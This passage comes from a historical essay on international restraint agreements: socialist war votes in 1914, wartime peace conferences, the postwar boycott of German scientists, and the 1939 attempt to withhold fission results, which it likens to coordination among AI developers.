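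But most of the leaders did not act as if they had made a bargain with the government. They were still organising demonstrations in the last week of July, and they sent two colleagues abroad because they expected to be arrested. On 27 July Ebert refused to cut short his holiday because he was sure there would be no war. Reformism did not predict who would support the war either. Mulholland (2015), in *‘Marxists of Strict Observance’?*, cites S. F. Kissen's finding that whether a socialist supported the war did not generally depend on his place on the left, centre or right of the movement. Guesde, for example, was as strict a Marxist as any in the French party, and he joined the war cabinet.

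The leaders pleaded that they could do nothing, and for Austria this is convincing. By the time of the Brussels meeting, the Austrian party had lost its newspapers, its right to hold meetings and its parliament, and Němec told his colleagues that anyone who resisted mobilisation would hang. An earlier strike in Italy gives no reason to think that one would have succeeded in 1914. When Italy attacked Ottoman Libya in 1911, Italian socialists and unions called a 24-hour general strike, but the war went on for a year.

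In Germany, the SPD's helplessness explains why nobody called a strike, but not why its deputies voted for the war credits. They could have refused the credits without stopping the war, since the other parties had enough votes to pass them. They could also have abstained, as Bebel and Wilhelm Liebknecht, Karl's father, had done in July 1870 at the start of the war with France. Refusal would have carried a real risk of suppression. Bebel later went to prison for opposing the 1870 war, and in 1914 the party executive was making plans to save the party's organisation. Still, the deputies had a choice, and 14 of them argued against approving the credits.

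### Was the vote consistent with doctrine?

Mulholland argues that socialists in 1914 were trying to act on their ideals, not abandoning them, because the movement had always allowed a nation to defend itself. Much of the record before 1914 supports him. In 1870 the First International, the predecessor of the Second, accepted that Germany was fighting a war of defence against Napoleon III. After the emperor fell and the German army marched on Paris, it told French workers to do their duty as citizens. In 1891 Friedrich Engels, Marx's closest collaborator, wrote to Bebel that German socialists would have to fight any aggressor who helped Russia, since defeat would finish the movement for twenty years. That autumn Bebel told a party congress that they would resist a Russian attack.

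Some socialists opposed this exception for defensive wars, but they lost. The Dutch delegate Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis warned in the 1890s that socialists who separated aggressive from defensive wars would end up betraying one another. The congress of 1893 voted by a large majority against his proposal for a strike against any war. Hervé also lost in 1907. When Jaurès explained the Stuttgart resolution to a Paris audience, he put the right and duty of nations to defend their independence before the duty of workers to prevent war.

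The votes of 1914 were consistent with what most socialists had been telling one another for forty years, that a party could support a war if its country was attacked. Yet the Stuttgart resolution contains no such exception. Its closest provision is a demand to replace standing armies with an armed people for national defence. The exception existed in speeches, letters and precedents, and nobody had defined an attack or settled who would decide whether one had occurred.

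The doctrine also did not settle whether this war was defensive. Haase and Braun told the chancellor on 26 July that it was not, but eight days later most of their colleagues decided that it was. Their principles had not changed, but Russia had mobilised, and the SPD had feared Russia long before the crisis. When the editors of *Vorwärts*, the party's main newspaper, argued on 30 July over what line to take, Friedrich Stampfer wanted to declare that the party would not sacrifice its women and children to the Cossacks.

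### Voters, parties and unions

Ugur Cinar and Cinar look for the cause inside each country. Germany's SPD risked losing members and seats if it opposed a war. After it opposed the annexation of Alsace-Lorraine in the war of 1870, its membership fell from 13,147 to 6,225 within a year. In 1906 it refused money for a colonial war in Africa, and at the next election it fell from 79 seats to 43. Its unions were rich, legal and close to the party, and they feared strikes. Employers had responded to the May Day stoppages of 1906 by locking out at least 32,000 workers in four cities. Party and union leaders met in secret that year and decided against a general strike.

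In France, by contrast, the unions were independent of the party and more radical than its leaders, and they had sometimes gained from strikes. The French party had united only in 1905, and supporting a general strike was one of the concessions it had to make to keep its wings together.

The French and German parties' different situations at home explain well why the International had no common plan. Each party argued at Stuttgart for the policy that suited it, and the compromise left both free to follow their own. These differences explain the votes of 4 August much less well, because the two parties voted the same way despite them. The French unions, which had talked about a general strike for years, did not strike either. The electoral contrast is also out of date for 1914. Ugur Cinar and Cinar compare 35 German seats in 1890 with seven French seats in 1889, but by 1914 the French party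 had about a hundred deputies and so had seats to protect too.

Ugur Cinar and Cinar's argument does better outside the two countries they chose. The Russian socialists at Brussels described themselves as a secret and unorganised party, and the Serbian party was tiny. Neither had much of a legal organisation to protect, and both refused the war credits, as the argument would predict. Two cases can't prove a rule, though, and the Russian deputies did suffer for their refusal.

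### How the exception undid the pledge

The exception for self-defence gave any party that was afraid, loyal or worried about its voters a reason to support its government, and most other member parties had always accepted that reason. But the exception did not force any party to do so, since Serbia's socialists had the strongest claim to self-defence and did not use it.

Each party also decided for itself whether its country had been attacked, relying largely on facts from its own government. In Berlin the main fact was the Russian mobilisation, as Bethmann had made sure it would be. In Paris it was the German declaration of war, and in Brussels the invasion of Belgium. The Belgian party was plainly right, but German deputies had to disregard what their own party had written about Austria and its German ally on 25 July to reach the same conclusion. A pledge that lapses whenever a member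 believes its country has been attacked will lapse even if the belief is false. If the parties on both sides believe it, both can support their governments and still claim to have kept their word.

An exception for defensive war can also release a party that does not believe its own country has been attacked. In the earlier assurance game, each party needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will oppose the war before it will do so itself. Suppose the German party thinks there is a 60% chance that the French party will believe France has been attacked. It can then be at most 40% confident that the French party will oppose the war, so it will support its own government even if it does not think Germany has been attacked.

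Francisco Herreros, whose study Ugur Cinar and Cinar discuss, argues that the German and French socialist parties both wanted peace but voted for war because each expected the other to do so. Ugur Cinar and Cinar reply that better information would not have been enough, because domestic conditions kept the parties from agreeing on anything to coordinate. Müller's report supports their reply, since it gave the German deputies fairly accurate information about the French and this weakened the case for refusing the war credits.

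Once the war had begun, the exception made it impossible to agree on who had broken the pledge. In 1915, the Balkan socialist Christian Rakovsky observed that before 1914 socialists in every country had thought it their duty to blame their own government. Now the French blamed Germany and the Germans blamed Russia. The parties had no common judge to settle this, and they would not meet. Only minorities and neutrals later sought out socialists from the other side, at Zimmerwald and Stockholm.

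The International had once come close to a better rule. At Stuttgart, Jaurès proposed, with Bebel's full support, that socialists should judge a government by whether it would submit the dispute to arbitration. They would resist a government that refused and support one that was willing but was attacked anyway. Outsiders can check how a government answered an offer of arbitration much more easily than they can determine who started a war. But the resolution only expressed the conviction that arbitration would one day replace war.

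In July 1914 this test would have counted against Austria-Hungary, which refused to let anyone arbitrate its dispute with Serbia, and against Germany, which backed it. The duty to resist would have fallen on the Austrian and German socialist parties. But the Austrians were already under martial law, and the Germans had maintained since 1907 that a strike was impossible. A clearer rule would have shown which parties had to act, but it would not have made them able or willing to do so.

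The parties also had little time to act. Jaurès wanted the strike to begin during the preparations for war, before any country could present itself as the victim. In 1914 that meant starting it in the seven days between the Austrian ultimatum and the Russian mobilisation. The congress due to debate the strike was to open ten days after the mobilisation.

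## How the First World War stopped meetings between enemies

War can end contact between private bodies because a government forbids its citizens to meet the enemy or because the citizens no longer want to. Either makes shared limits harder to keep, since rivals who never meet can't settle whether someone has breached a limit, adjust it or reassure each other. Contact can resume as soon as the government lifts its ban, unless the members have turned against one another.

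### Constance and The Hague

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the Church Peace Union in February 1914. According to Carnegie Council's *Hope Rises from Ashes of World War I*, he hoped that friendships between church leaders would spread trust to their congregations. The Union's first large project was a conference at Constance, on Germany's border with Switzerland. The 153 church leaders it invited were to meet there on 1 August 1914, the day Germany declared war on Russia.

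Those who had managed to arrive telegraphed the European powers on 2 August, pleading with Christian governments to avoid war. In the telegram, which Brett reprints, they describe themselves as members of thirty denominations from twelve countries. By the next day the foreigners had to think about getting home, and they left Germany by train. Henry Hodgkin, a British Quaker, and Friedrich Siegmund-Schultze, a German Lutheran pastor, parted on the platform at Cologne, promising that they could never be at war with each other. The Friend's *As we are one in Christ, and can never be at war…* dates their parting to 4 August, the day Britain entered the war.

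The Constance conference broke up because its members were about to be stranded in an enemy country, not because anyone had banned it. It still produced two lasting organisations, the Fellowship of Reconciliation and the World Alliance for International Friendship Through the Churches. The Fellowship traces its origin to the promise at Cologne. The World Alliance had councils in thirty countries for a time, though according to Bryn Mawr College mostly the British and American ones were active.

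The women's congress at The Hague met nine months into the war, in late April 1915. Women from neutral and warring countries planned it in Amsterdam that February, and British, Dutch and German women each promised to raise a third of the money. They invited women's organisations and individual women worldwide. Members had to agree that states should settle their disputes peacefully and that women should have the vote. The rules barred debate on who was responsible for the war.

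*Women at the Hague*, by three American delegates (Addams, Balch and Hamilton, 1915), gives membership figures for the women's congress there that add up to about 1,130. A thousand of the members were Dutch. Only 53 came from countries then at war, with 43 from Germany, Austria and Hungary and ten from Belgium, Britain and Canada.

About 180 more British women had wanted to go to The Hague. The government issued passports to between 20 and 25 of them, and The Men Who Said No's *Women Working for Peace* says the Home Secretary chose who received them. Even these women could not sail, because the authorities then stopped all traffic between England and Holland. The stoppage may not have been aimed at them, since it also halted the mail. The three British women who took part had either arrived earlier or come by way of America. No French or Russian women came, and the Dutch Nationaal Archief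 records that many German women got no further than the border.

The American delegates sailed on a Dutch ship, the *Noordam*, which the British held off Dover for four days. The passengers could not land, and censors removed any hint of the ship's position from their telegrams. On 26 April the American Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, asked his ambassador in London to raise the matter with the Foreign Office. The ambassador told the delegates he could do nothing, and twenty minutes later the ship was free to go. The delegates reached The Hague on the evening the congress opened.

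The congress passed twenty resolutions. In the most practical, it asked neutral governments to set up a standing conference that would put peace proposals to both sides without waiting for an armistice. In another, it noted that most people in every warring country believed they were fighting in self-defence, and concluded that their differences could be reconciled. The same belief had split the socialist parties in 1914, but the women could treat it as common ground because they had agreed not to discuss which side was right.

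Envoys from the congress then visited 14 capitals and made 35 visits to governments. Ministers on both sides of the war said they would not object to a conference of neutrals, and one prime minister called the proposal the sanest his office had received in six months. These assurances were not binding, and the envoys published them without naming the ministers. No neutral government called the conference. The carmaker Henry Ford paid for an unofficial one in Stockholm in 1916, but the countries at war ignored it.

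### Zimmerwald and Stockholm

In September 1915, 38 socialists from eleven countries met at Zimmerwald, a village near Bern. Robert Grimm, the Swiss socialist who organised the meeting, booked the rooms under the pretence that they were for a society of bird-watchers. The British government refused passports to the British delegates. Karl Liebknecht could only send a letter, because the German army had conscripted him, and his ally Rosa Luxemburg was in prison. But Georg Ledebour came from Berlin, and he and another German joined two French trade unionists in signing a statement that this was not their war.

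The delegates issued a manifesto for peace without annexations or indemnities and set up a permanent commission. They had little influence in 1915 because nearly all of them were in the minority in their own parties. That changed in March 1917, when revolution overthrew the tsar and put several Zimmerwald parties at the head of the Petrograd Soviet, the council of workers and soldiers in the Russian capital. In May the Soviet made the same peace terms the basis for a general socialist peace conference.

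In 1917, Dutch and Scandinavian socialists planned a conference in Stockholm. According to Meynell's *The Stockholm Conference of 1917*, the first refusals came from the parties themselves. Camille Huysmans, the secretary of the Second International, sent out the invitations on 22 April, and within days the executive of the British Labour Party and the majority of the French socialists had declined. On the far left, the German Spartacists also declined because they refused to sit with their country's pro-war socialists, and the Bolsheviks refused to sit with pro-war socialists from any country.

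The French party changed its mind at the end of May, after two of its deputies returned from Petrograd convinced that Russia would stay in the war only if there was a conference. The Labour executive followed on 25 July, by nine votes to four, after Arthur Henderson had made the same journey. Henderson was also a member of the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who ran the British war effort.

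By then governments had become the main obstacle. On 22 May the American Secretary of State told his embassies that no socialist would get a passport for Stockholm (Lansing, 1917, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*). Three leading American socialists, Morris Hillquit, Victor Berger and Algernon Lee, had to stay at home, the New York Call reported the next day (*Hillquit, Berger, and Lee Can't Sail*, 1917). The organisers telegraphed President Wilson that they had based the conference on principles from one of his own speeches, but this changed nothing. The French government also refused passports on 1 June.

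Britain took longer to decide. In May, when German submarines were sinking enough ships to threaten the food supply and the French army was in mutiny, the prime minister, David Lloyd George, was inclined to let the socialists go. A conference might offer a way out of the war without admitting how badly it was going, and it would not bind him. Meynell, in *The Stockholm Conference of 1917, Part II*, explains why he changed his mind in late July. The Russian offensive had failed, so there was less reason to please Petrograd. Convoys were reducing the losses at sea, and American troops were on their way. Sir George Buchanan, the British ambassador in Petrograd, still advised sending delegates, since the conference could not bind Britain and a boycott would leave the Germans unopposed there.

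On 10 August a Labour congress voted by more than three to one to take part in the Stockholm conference, and Henderson left the government the next day. According to the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *The Stockholm Conference*, the minister Andrew Bonar Law told the House of Commons on 13 August that British subjects could not legally confer with enemies without a licence from the Crown, and that the government would not grant one. In September the organisers postponed the conference, blaming Italy, France, Britain and the United States for refusing passports, and it never met.

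Historians disagree about how much the passports mattered. 1914-1918-Online attributes the repeated postponements to quarrels among the organisers. Meynell gives most weight to Lloyd George and Lenin. Lenin wanted a new International, not a revival of the old one. The conference lost its best chance with the British because of the delays, but the American and French refusals came before the first postponed date, 10 June, so a more punctual conference would still have lacked two of the main Allied countries. By August the large British and French parties had agreed to go, and only their governments were stopping them.

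A conference might still have failed. The British and French parties had insisted that its decisions not bind them. The French minister Albert Thomas and several colleagues wanted to open with the question of war guilt and walk out if the Germans would not accept it. This would have reversed the rule at The Hague, and the Germans probably could not have agreed to it. Thirty-four French socialist deputies had already signed a declaration against taking part.

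### Why governments used passports

Before 1914 people could cross most European borders without a passport, but during the war they needed a passport and permission to leave. By refusing passports, a government could keep people from a meeting without banning it, proving an offence or imprisoning anyone. It could also stop a conference outside its jurisdiction, because a meeting between enemies had little point if one side was missing. The Swedish government was willing to host the socialists and the German government was willing to let its own attend, but a government on the other side could still stop the conference by refusing passports to its socialists.

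Passports also let governments choose who met whom. In the spring of 1917 Britain and France sent pro-war socialists to Petrograd at public expense to persuade the Russians to go on fighting. The German government let Lenin cross Germany by train because it expected him to press for immediate peace. Public hostility could also keep people at home. When the British government agreed to let anti-war socialists travel to Russia, the seamen's union refused to carry them.

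In August, Alexander Kerensky, the Russian prime minister, told the American ambassador, Francis, that refusing passports had given the conference an importance it would otherwise have lacked (*The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State*). Kerensky said that Russia would issue passports because a refusal would be impolitic.

### How the scientists broke with one another

Scientists were unusually international before the war. The leading academies formed an International Association of Academies in 1899. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reports that scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

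Governments and blockades caused much of the wartime collapse, but scientists were also attacking one another within weeks. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, published a manifesto defending their country's conduct. It consists largely of denials beginning "It is not true", including a denial that German soldiers had harmed Belgian civilians except in the bitterest self-defence. The army had shot thousands of civilians and burned the university library at Louvain. Two weeks after the manifesto, about 3,000 German university teachers endorsed a declaration that Europe's culture depended on a German victory. The Berlin physiologist Georg Nicolai wrote a counter-appeal to Europeans, but only three others signed it, including Albert Einstein.

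More than a hundred British scholars replied in *The Times*. They rejected the charges against Britain but wrote of their respect, and in some cases friendship, for the Germans who had signed. The chemist William Ramsay was harsher, accusing German scientists in *Nature* of wanting world supremacy for their race and already proposing restrictions on them for after the war. French universities sent an answer to universities in neutral countries, and in 1915 the Academy of Sciences in Paris struck German signatories off its list of foreign members.

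The Protestant churches divided in a similar way, four years after celebrating their cooperation at a missionary conference in Edinburgh. At the end of August 1914, leaders of the German Protestant missions appealed to Protestants abroad to keep the war out of the mission fields and preserve their fellowship. French Protestants sided against Germany, as the title of Bailey's *The Verdict of French Protestantism Against Germany in the First World War* indicates.

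Shortly before the armistice, Allied scientists declared that they would not resume personal relations with their enemies "until the Central Powers can be readmitted into the concert of civilized nations". More than 200 of them, from twelve countries, then founded the International Research Council to replace the Association of Academies. The council's statutes excluded Germany and its former allies, and the council also kept their scientists out of many congresses that had no formal tie to it. Organisers excluded Germans from every international scientific congress in 1919, about 85% in 1920 and about half in 1924 and 1925.

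Mathematicians had planned to hold their 1916 congress in neutral Stockholm. After the war they met instead in Strasbourg, which France had just recovered from Germany. Seventy Germans had attended the 1912 congress, but none attended in 1920 or 1924. The organisers of the Solvay conferences, small meetings of the world's leading physicists, also excluded Germans but made an exception for Einstein. He declined in 1924 because they had not invited any of his German colleagues.

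The boycott of German scientists lasted seven years after the peace treaty, so wartime travel restrictions cannot explain it. Work on weapons does not explain it either, since chemists on both sides had developed poison gas. Neutral scientists proposed readmitting the Germans in 1922, but the Allied majority voted them down. Scientists had followed their governments into the quarrel in 1914, but they were slower to reconcile. The Council agreed to readmit the Germans only in June 1926, eight months after the Locarno agreements had reconciled the French and German governments, and the German academies then turned down its invitation.

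### What the break cost science

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues digitised two worldwide directories of university professors, from 1900 and 1914, and used them to work out the nationality of papers in 160 leading journals. For each of 35,126 papers, they counted how many of its references to research from the previous five years were to work from the author's own country, from foreign countries on the same side, and from the enemy side.

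After 1914 the enemy's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share. Iaria and colleagues call this a decline of about 85%, but that figure combines the fall in references to enemy research with the rise in references to work from home. The three shares add up to roughly one, so it is possible to separate the two. On that calculation, the enemy's share fell by about half, from about 26% before the war to an average of about 14% afterwards. At its lowest, around 1919, it was about 7%, a fall of almost three-quarters from the pre-war level.

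When scientists cited less new work from enemy countries, it was more likely because they had not seen it than out of spite. They went on citing what the enemy had published before the war as much as ever. The stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals also support this explanation. A German chemistry journal that used to take 26 days to arrive took about 500 in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* went from 10 days to 27. Papers by scientists in neutral countries show no fall in foreign citations.

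Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on output by following 8,734 scientists from 1905 to 1930 and comparing fields that had depended on the enemy's best work with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of the most important research that American biochemists cited (the 1% that later drew the most citations) came from the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if they had relied on enemy research as little as the biologists did. Fields that had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

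The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole field on one side of the war, such as the drafting of chemists into weapons work. It is less certain that the division between enemies caused the losses. Scientists who had depended on foreign research from their own side seem to have lost about half as much, but a gap of that size could arise by chance about one time in seven. The gap is clearer under some broader definitions of top research. The fields that had relied on enemy research also failed to catch up by 1930, although the journals were arriving on time again by 1927, so either the damage was lasting or something else was holding those fields back.

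### What survived, and whether it changed anything

Most of the contact that survived the war went through neutral countries. The Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter received Einstein's papers on general relativity and sent them to Arthur Eddington in England, who tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919. Eddington was a Quaker and did not want to shun a German physicist. In Berlin, Max Planck, who had signed the manifesto of the 93, persuaded the Prussian Academy to put off any expulsion of its French members until after the war. In 1916 he qualified his support for the manifesto in an open letter to Hendrik Lorentz, a Dutch colleague whom both sides trusted. Unlike meetings, letters between two people required no passports, and the writers did not have to answer to a congress at home.

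Small groups of dissenters also managed to meet. In September 1917, while the large socialist parties were waiting for passports, the Zimmerwald group held its own conference in Stockholm. Germans, Austrians, Russians and Romanians attended, but the British, French and Italian delegates could not get passports. Governments tried harder to stop people with influence. Henderson, who could have spoken for millions of trade unionists, never left for Stockholm. Those who did meet their enemies mostly had little influence at home, unlike some of the scientists who met their counterparts from the other side during the Cold War.

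This makes the meetings a poor test of what contact between influential people might have achieved. None of the meetings that took place directly changed any government's conduct. Jane Addams, who had presided over the women's congress at The Hague, took its resolutions to Wilson in 1915. Several of them resemble his Fourteen Points of January 1918, including those on open treaties, free seas and a league of nations, but liberals in many countries held the same ideas, so the resemblance doesn't prove that he took them from the women. Russia's new ministers adopted Zimmerwald's peace formula in May 1917, but it took a revolution to put them in office.

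Although the conference never met, it may have had more effect in Britain. After leaving the cabinet, Henderson turned to rebuilding the Labour Party, and in December 1917 Labour and the unions adopted their own statement of war aims. Eight days later Lloyd George set out the government's aims to a meeting of trade unionists, in terms much closer to Labour's than any he had used before. He was also responding to the Bolsheviks, who had published the Allies' secret treaties and opened peace talks with Germany, and he needed the unions to accept the conscription of more of their members.

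## The physicists' attempt to limit fission research in 1939

After the First World War, Allied scientists punished Germans by shutting them out of international congresses. In 1939 a few physicists in the United States tried to keep fission results from Germany because they feared what Hitler would do with them. This case comes closest to the position of AI developers now. The physicists who proposed the limit were doing the research themselves, they were competing with the people they had to persuade, and no government had asked them to hold back.

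In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process that physicists soon called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons to cause, on average, more than one further fission, the reaction would spread through the uranium by itself. Such a chain reaction could drive a power station or, if it spread fast enough, a bomb.

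### Szilard, Fermi and the letter to Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin when Hitler came to power, had been worrying about chain reactions for more than five years. He had patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they thought his reactions unworkable (rightly, at that stage), suspected he wanted money from the patent, and considered secrecy contrary to the practice of science.

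Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He thought at once of the two people most likely to look for neutrons from fission, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi, who had just reached Columbia University from Fascist Italy. Fermi's response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean taking precautions as if one were certain.

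Others at Columbia had the same worry. The physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook on 27 January that his group had agreed to keep its work "rigorously quiet" (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). It was already too late to hide fission itself, because Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had described the discovery at a conference in Washington the day before.

On 2 February Szilard wrote Joliot a tentative letter, the first in their surviving correspondence. He said he was writing only to explain a cable he might have to send in some weeks. If fission released more than one neutron, he wrote, it might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but had not decided anything.

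Szilard later remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons, but his letter doesn't ask for this. In it he only promised that the Americans would take Joliot's opinion seriously if Joliot himself concluded that publication should stop. Two days after that letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but said nothing about secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, now knew that they had a competitor, and they had no reason to think he would wait. After some weeks without a cable, they assumed that Szilard's group had dropped the idea. On 18 March, *Nature* printed their paper showing that fission does release neutrons.

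### The plan of March 1939

The Columbia physicists had also found the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them on 3 March, after Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and Fermi's group saw them in a different experiment. The two groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publishing them.

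Then they learned of the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. He also thought that continued silence would persuade Joliot to stop publishing too, because the Americans could read Joliot's results while he couldn't read theirs. Withholding results is the kind of penalty that can sustain restraint in a repeated game, but it would have hurt Joliot only if he needed the American results, and his group was working just as fast. The two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

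While Pegram hesitated, the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled his friend Halban on 31 March with a proposal he and Szilard had drafted. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Weisskopf sent a similar cable to Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Wigner called the matter urgent because the Americans would lose out if they withheld their papers while physicists elsewhere published.

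Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* to cooperate. In America, Szilard's group won over Merle Tuve's laboratory at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper before it appeared. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he joined. He drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on fission without cabling him first, though he apparently did not post it straight away.

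In that draft Bohr describes the plan as cooperation among "all the physics laboratories outside the dictatorship countries", so it was never a limit shared with the rival. Nobody asked Hahn or any other German to hold anything back, and the plan left out Soviet laboratories too. The members meant to continue the research and tell one another what they found. In modern terms, the plan was more like an agreement among American, British and French AI developers to hide their methods from China than a slowdown that Chinese developers had joined.

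### Joliot's refusal

Around 5 April Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled that the proposal to delay publication was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had reported on 24 February that Richard Roberts, in Tuve's laboratory, had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard explained that these neutrons were a harmless side effect, emitted some seconds after fission and too few to sustain a chain reaction. He added that Tuve's laboratory had promised to cooperate from then on, and asked whether the French would also delay their papers or thought that everything should be published. Joliot replied that he favoured publishing now.

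Smyth also blames a paper by an American. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, he writes that Joliot refused "apparently" because one letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. A Science Service report of 16 March probably added to the French group's annoyance by wrongly presenting their discovery as a confirmation of what Roberts had already found.

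Joliot gave his own reasons in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's motives and had found the question very awkward. His only reasons, he said, were that other people were working on fission and that journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained how much energy it could release. He supported an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. Taken literally, this condition would have included the Germans, but Joliot did not mention them or suggest how anyone might approach them.

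Joliot's colleagues later remembered more reasons, which Weart collected from testimony and interviews. If the group held back while others published, it would lose the credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much nearer than a bomb. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact, especially as its only backers seemed to be two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. And manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

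The doubt about the pact's backers came from poor information. Bohr, Blackett and Cockcroft all supported the plan, and Fermi was holding back his own paper, but none of them had written to tell the French. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the scheme more plausible to them. The worry about priority was harder to answer. Szilard's scheme would have recorded a date for each paper while journals held it back, but a dated, unpublished paper would not impress research funders.

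Pegram soon decided that secrecy was hopeless. He later told Szilard that a misunderstanding had contributed to his decision. Rabi had discovered that Goldhaber, in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and he concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. A week later *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

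One refusal could end the plan because everyone else had promised to hold back on the understanding that the French would too. If Joliot published, the others would give up credit for their work without keeping anything secret from the Germans. A voluntary limit is also more likely to fail the more members it needs. If ten laboratories decide independently and each is 90% likely to join, the chance that all ten join is 35%. Some refusals matter more than others, though. Copenhagen could have refused without giving anything away, because only the groups in Paris and New York were doing this experiment at the time.

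### What the Germans did next

Badash and colleagues say the French paper of 22 April prompted German scientists to act. Two days later, the physical chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. In Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The ministry called a conference for 29 April under the physicist Abraham Esau, and those present decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. Esau also banned the export of uranium compounds. When war broke out, Germany was the only world power with a military office devoted entirely to fission.

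The British government responded almost as quickly. On 26 April, after a warning from the physicist George Thomson, a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. There is less evidence of the Soviet response. The physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that it was now possible to build a bomb that would destroy a city. Igor Kurchatov, who later headed the Soviet bomb project, and others sent letters on uranium to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Weart thinks the French results may also have prompted these letters.

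If the French and the Americans had both kept quiet, the Germans would probably have started weeks or months later, but it is hard to believe that silence would have stopped them. Fission was a German discovery, and an American magazine had connected it with explosions as early as February. In June, Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published a review of research from around the world. He calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

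Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German project, later gave another reason for his government's interest. He wrote that news of American military funding for atomic research reached Germany almost as the war began. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* questions this, since Washington had not set aside any money to build a bomb. Badash and colleagues do record that the US Navy offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution, which turned it down. German officials may have feared an American bomb project in 1939, but none existed yet.

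### Whether silence alerted the Soviet Union

Rivals can also learn from a sudden halt in publication. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. Two years later Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin. The Nuclear Museum also dates his letters to Stalin and Kurchatov to 1942. Igor Golovin, an associate of Kurchatov, said that the complete lack of an American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb, according to a book by Herbert York that Ptak quotes.

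The silence therefore seems to have alerted at least one capable physicist, but it probably did not start the Soviet programme. Maslov had already urged a military nuclear programme in a letter to the defence commissar in February 1941, against the advice of leading scientists in Moscow. *Bomb geographies* attributes the Kremlin's greater interest to intelligence reports on British and American work, which began to arrive shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, before Flerov wrote to Stalin. An archivist's summary of a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, says that Stalin's first small programme began in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both his own scientists and intelligence reports. Flerov's letter may have helped prompt it. But even in Scientific Russia's account, the authorities recalled him from the front only in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed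 the Western project.

### Why control worked from 1940

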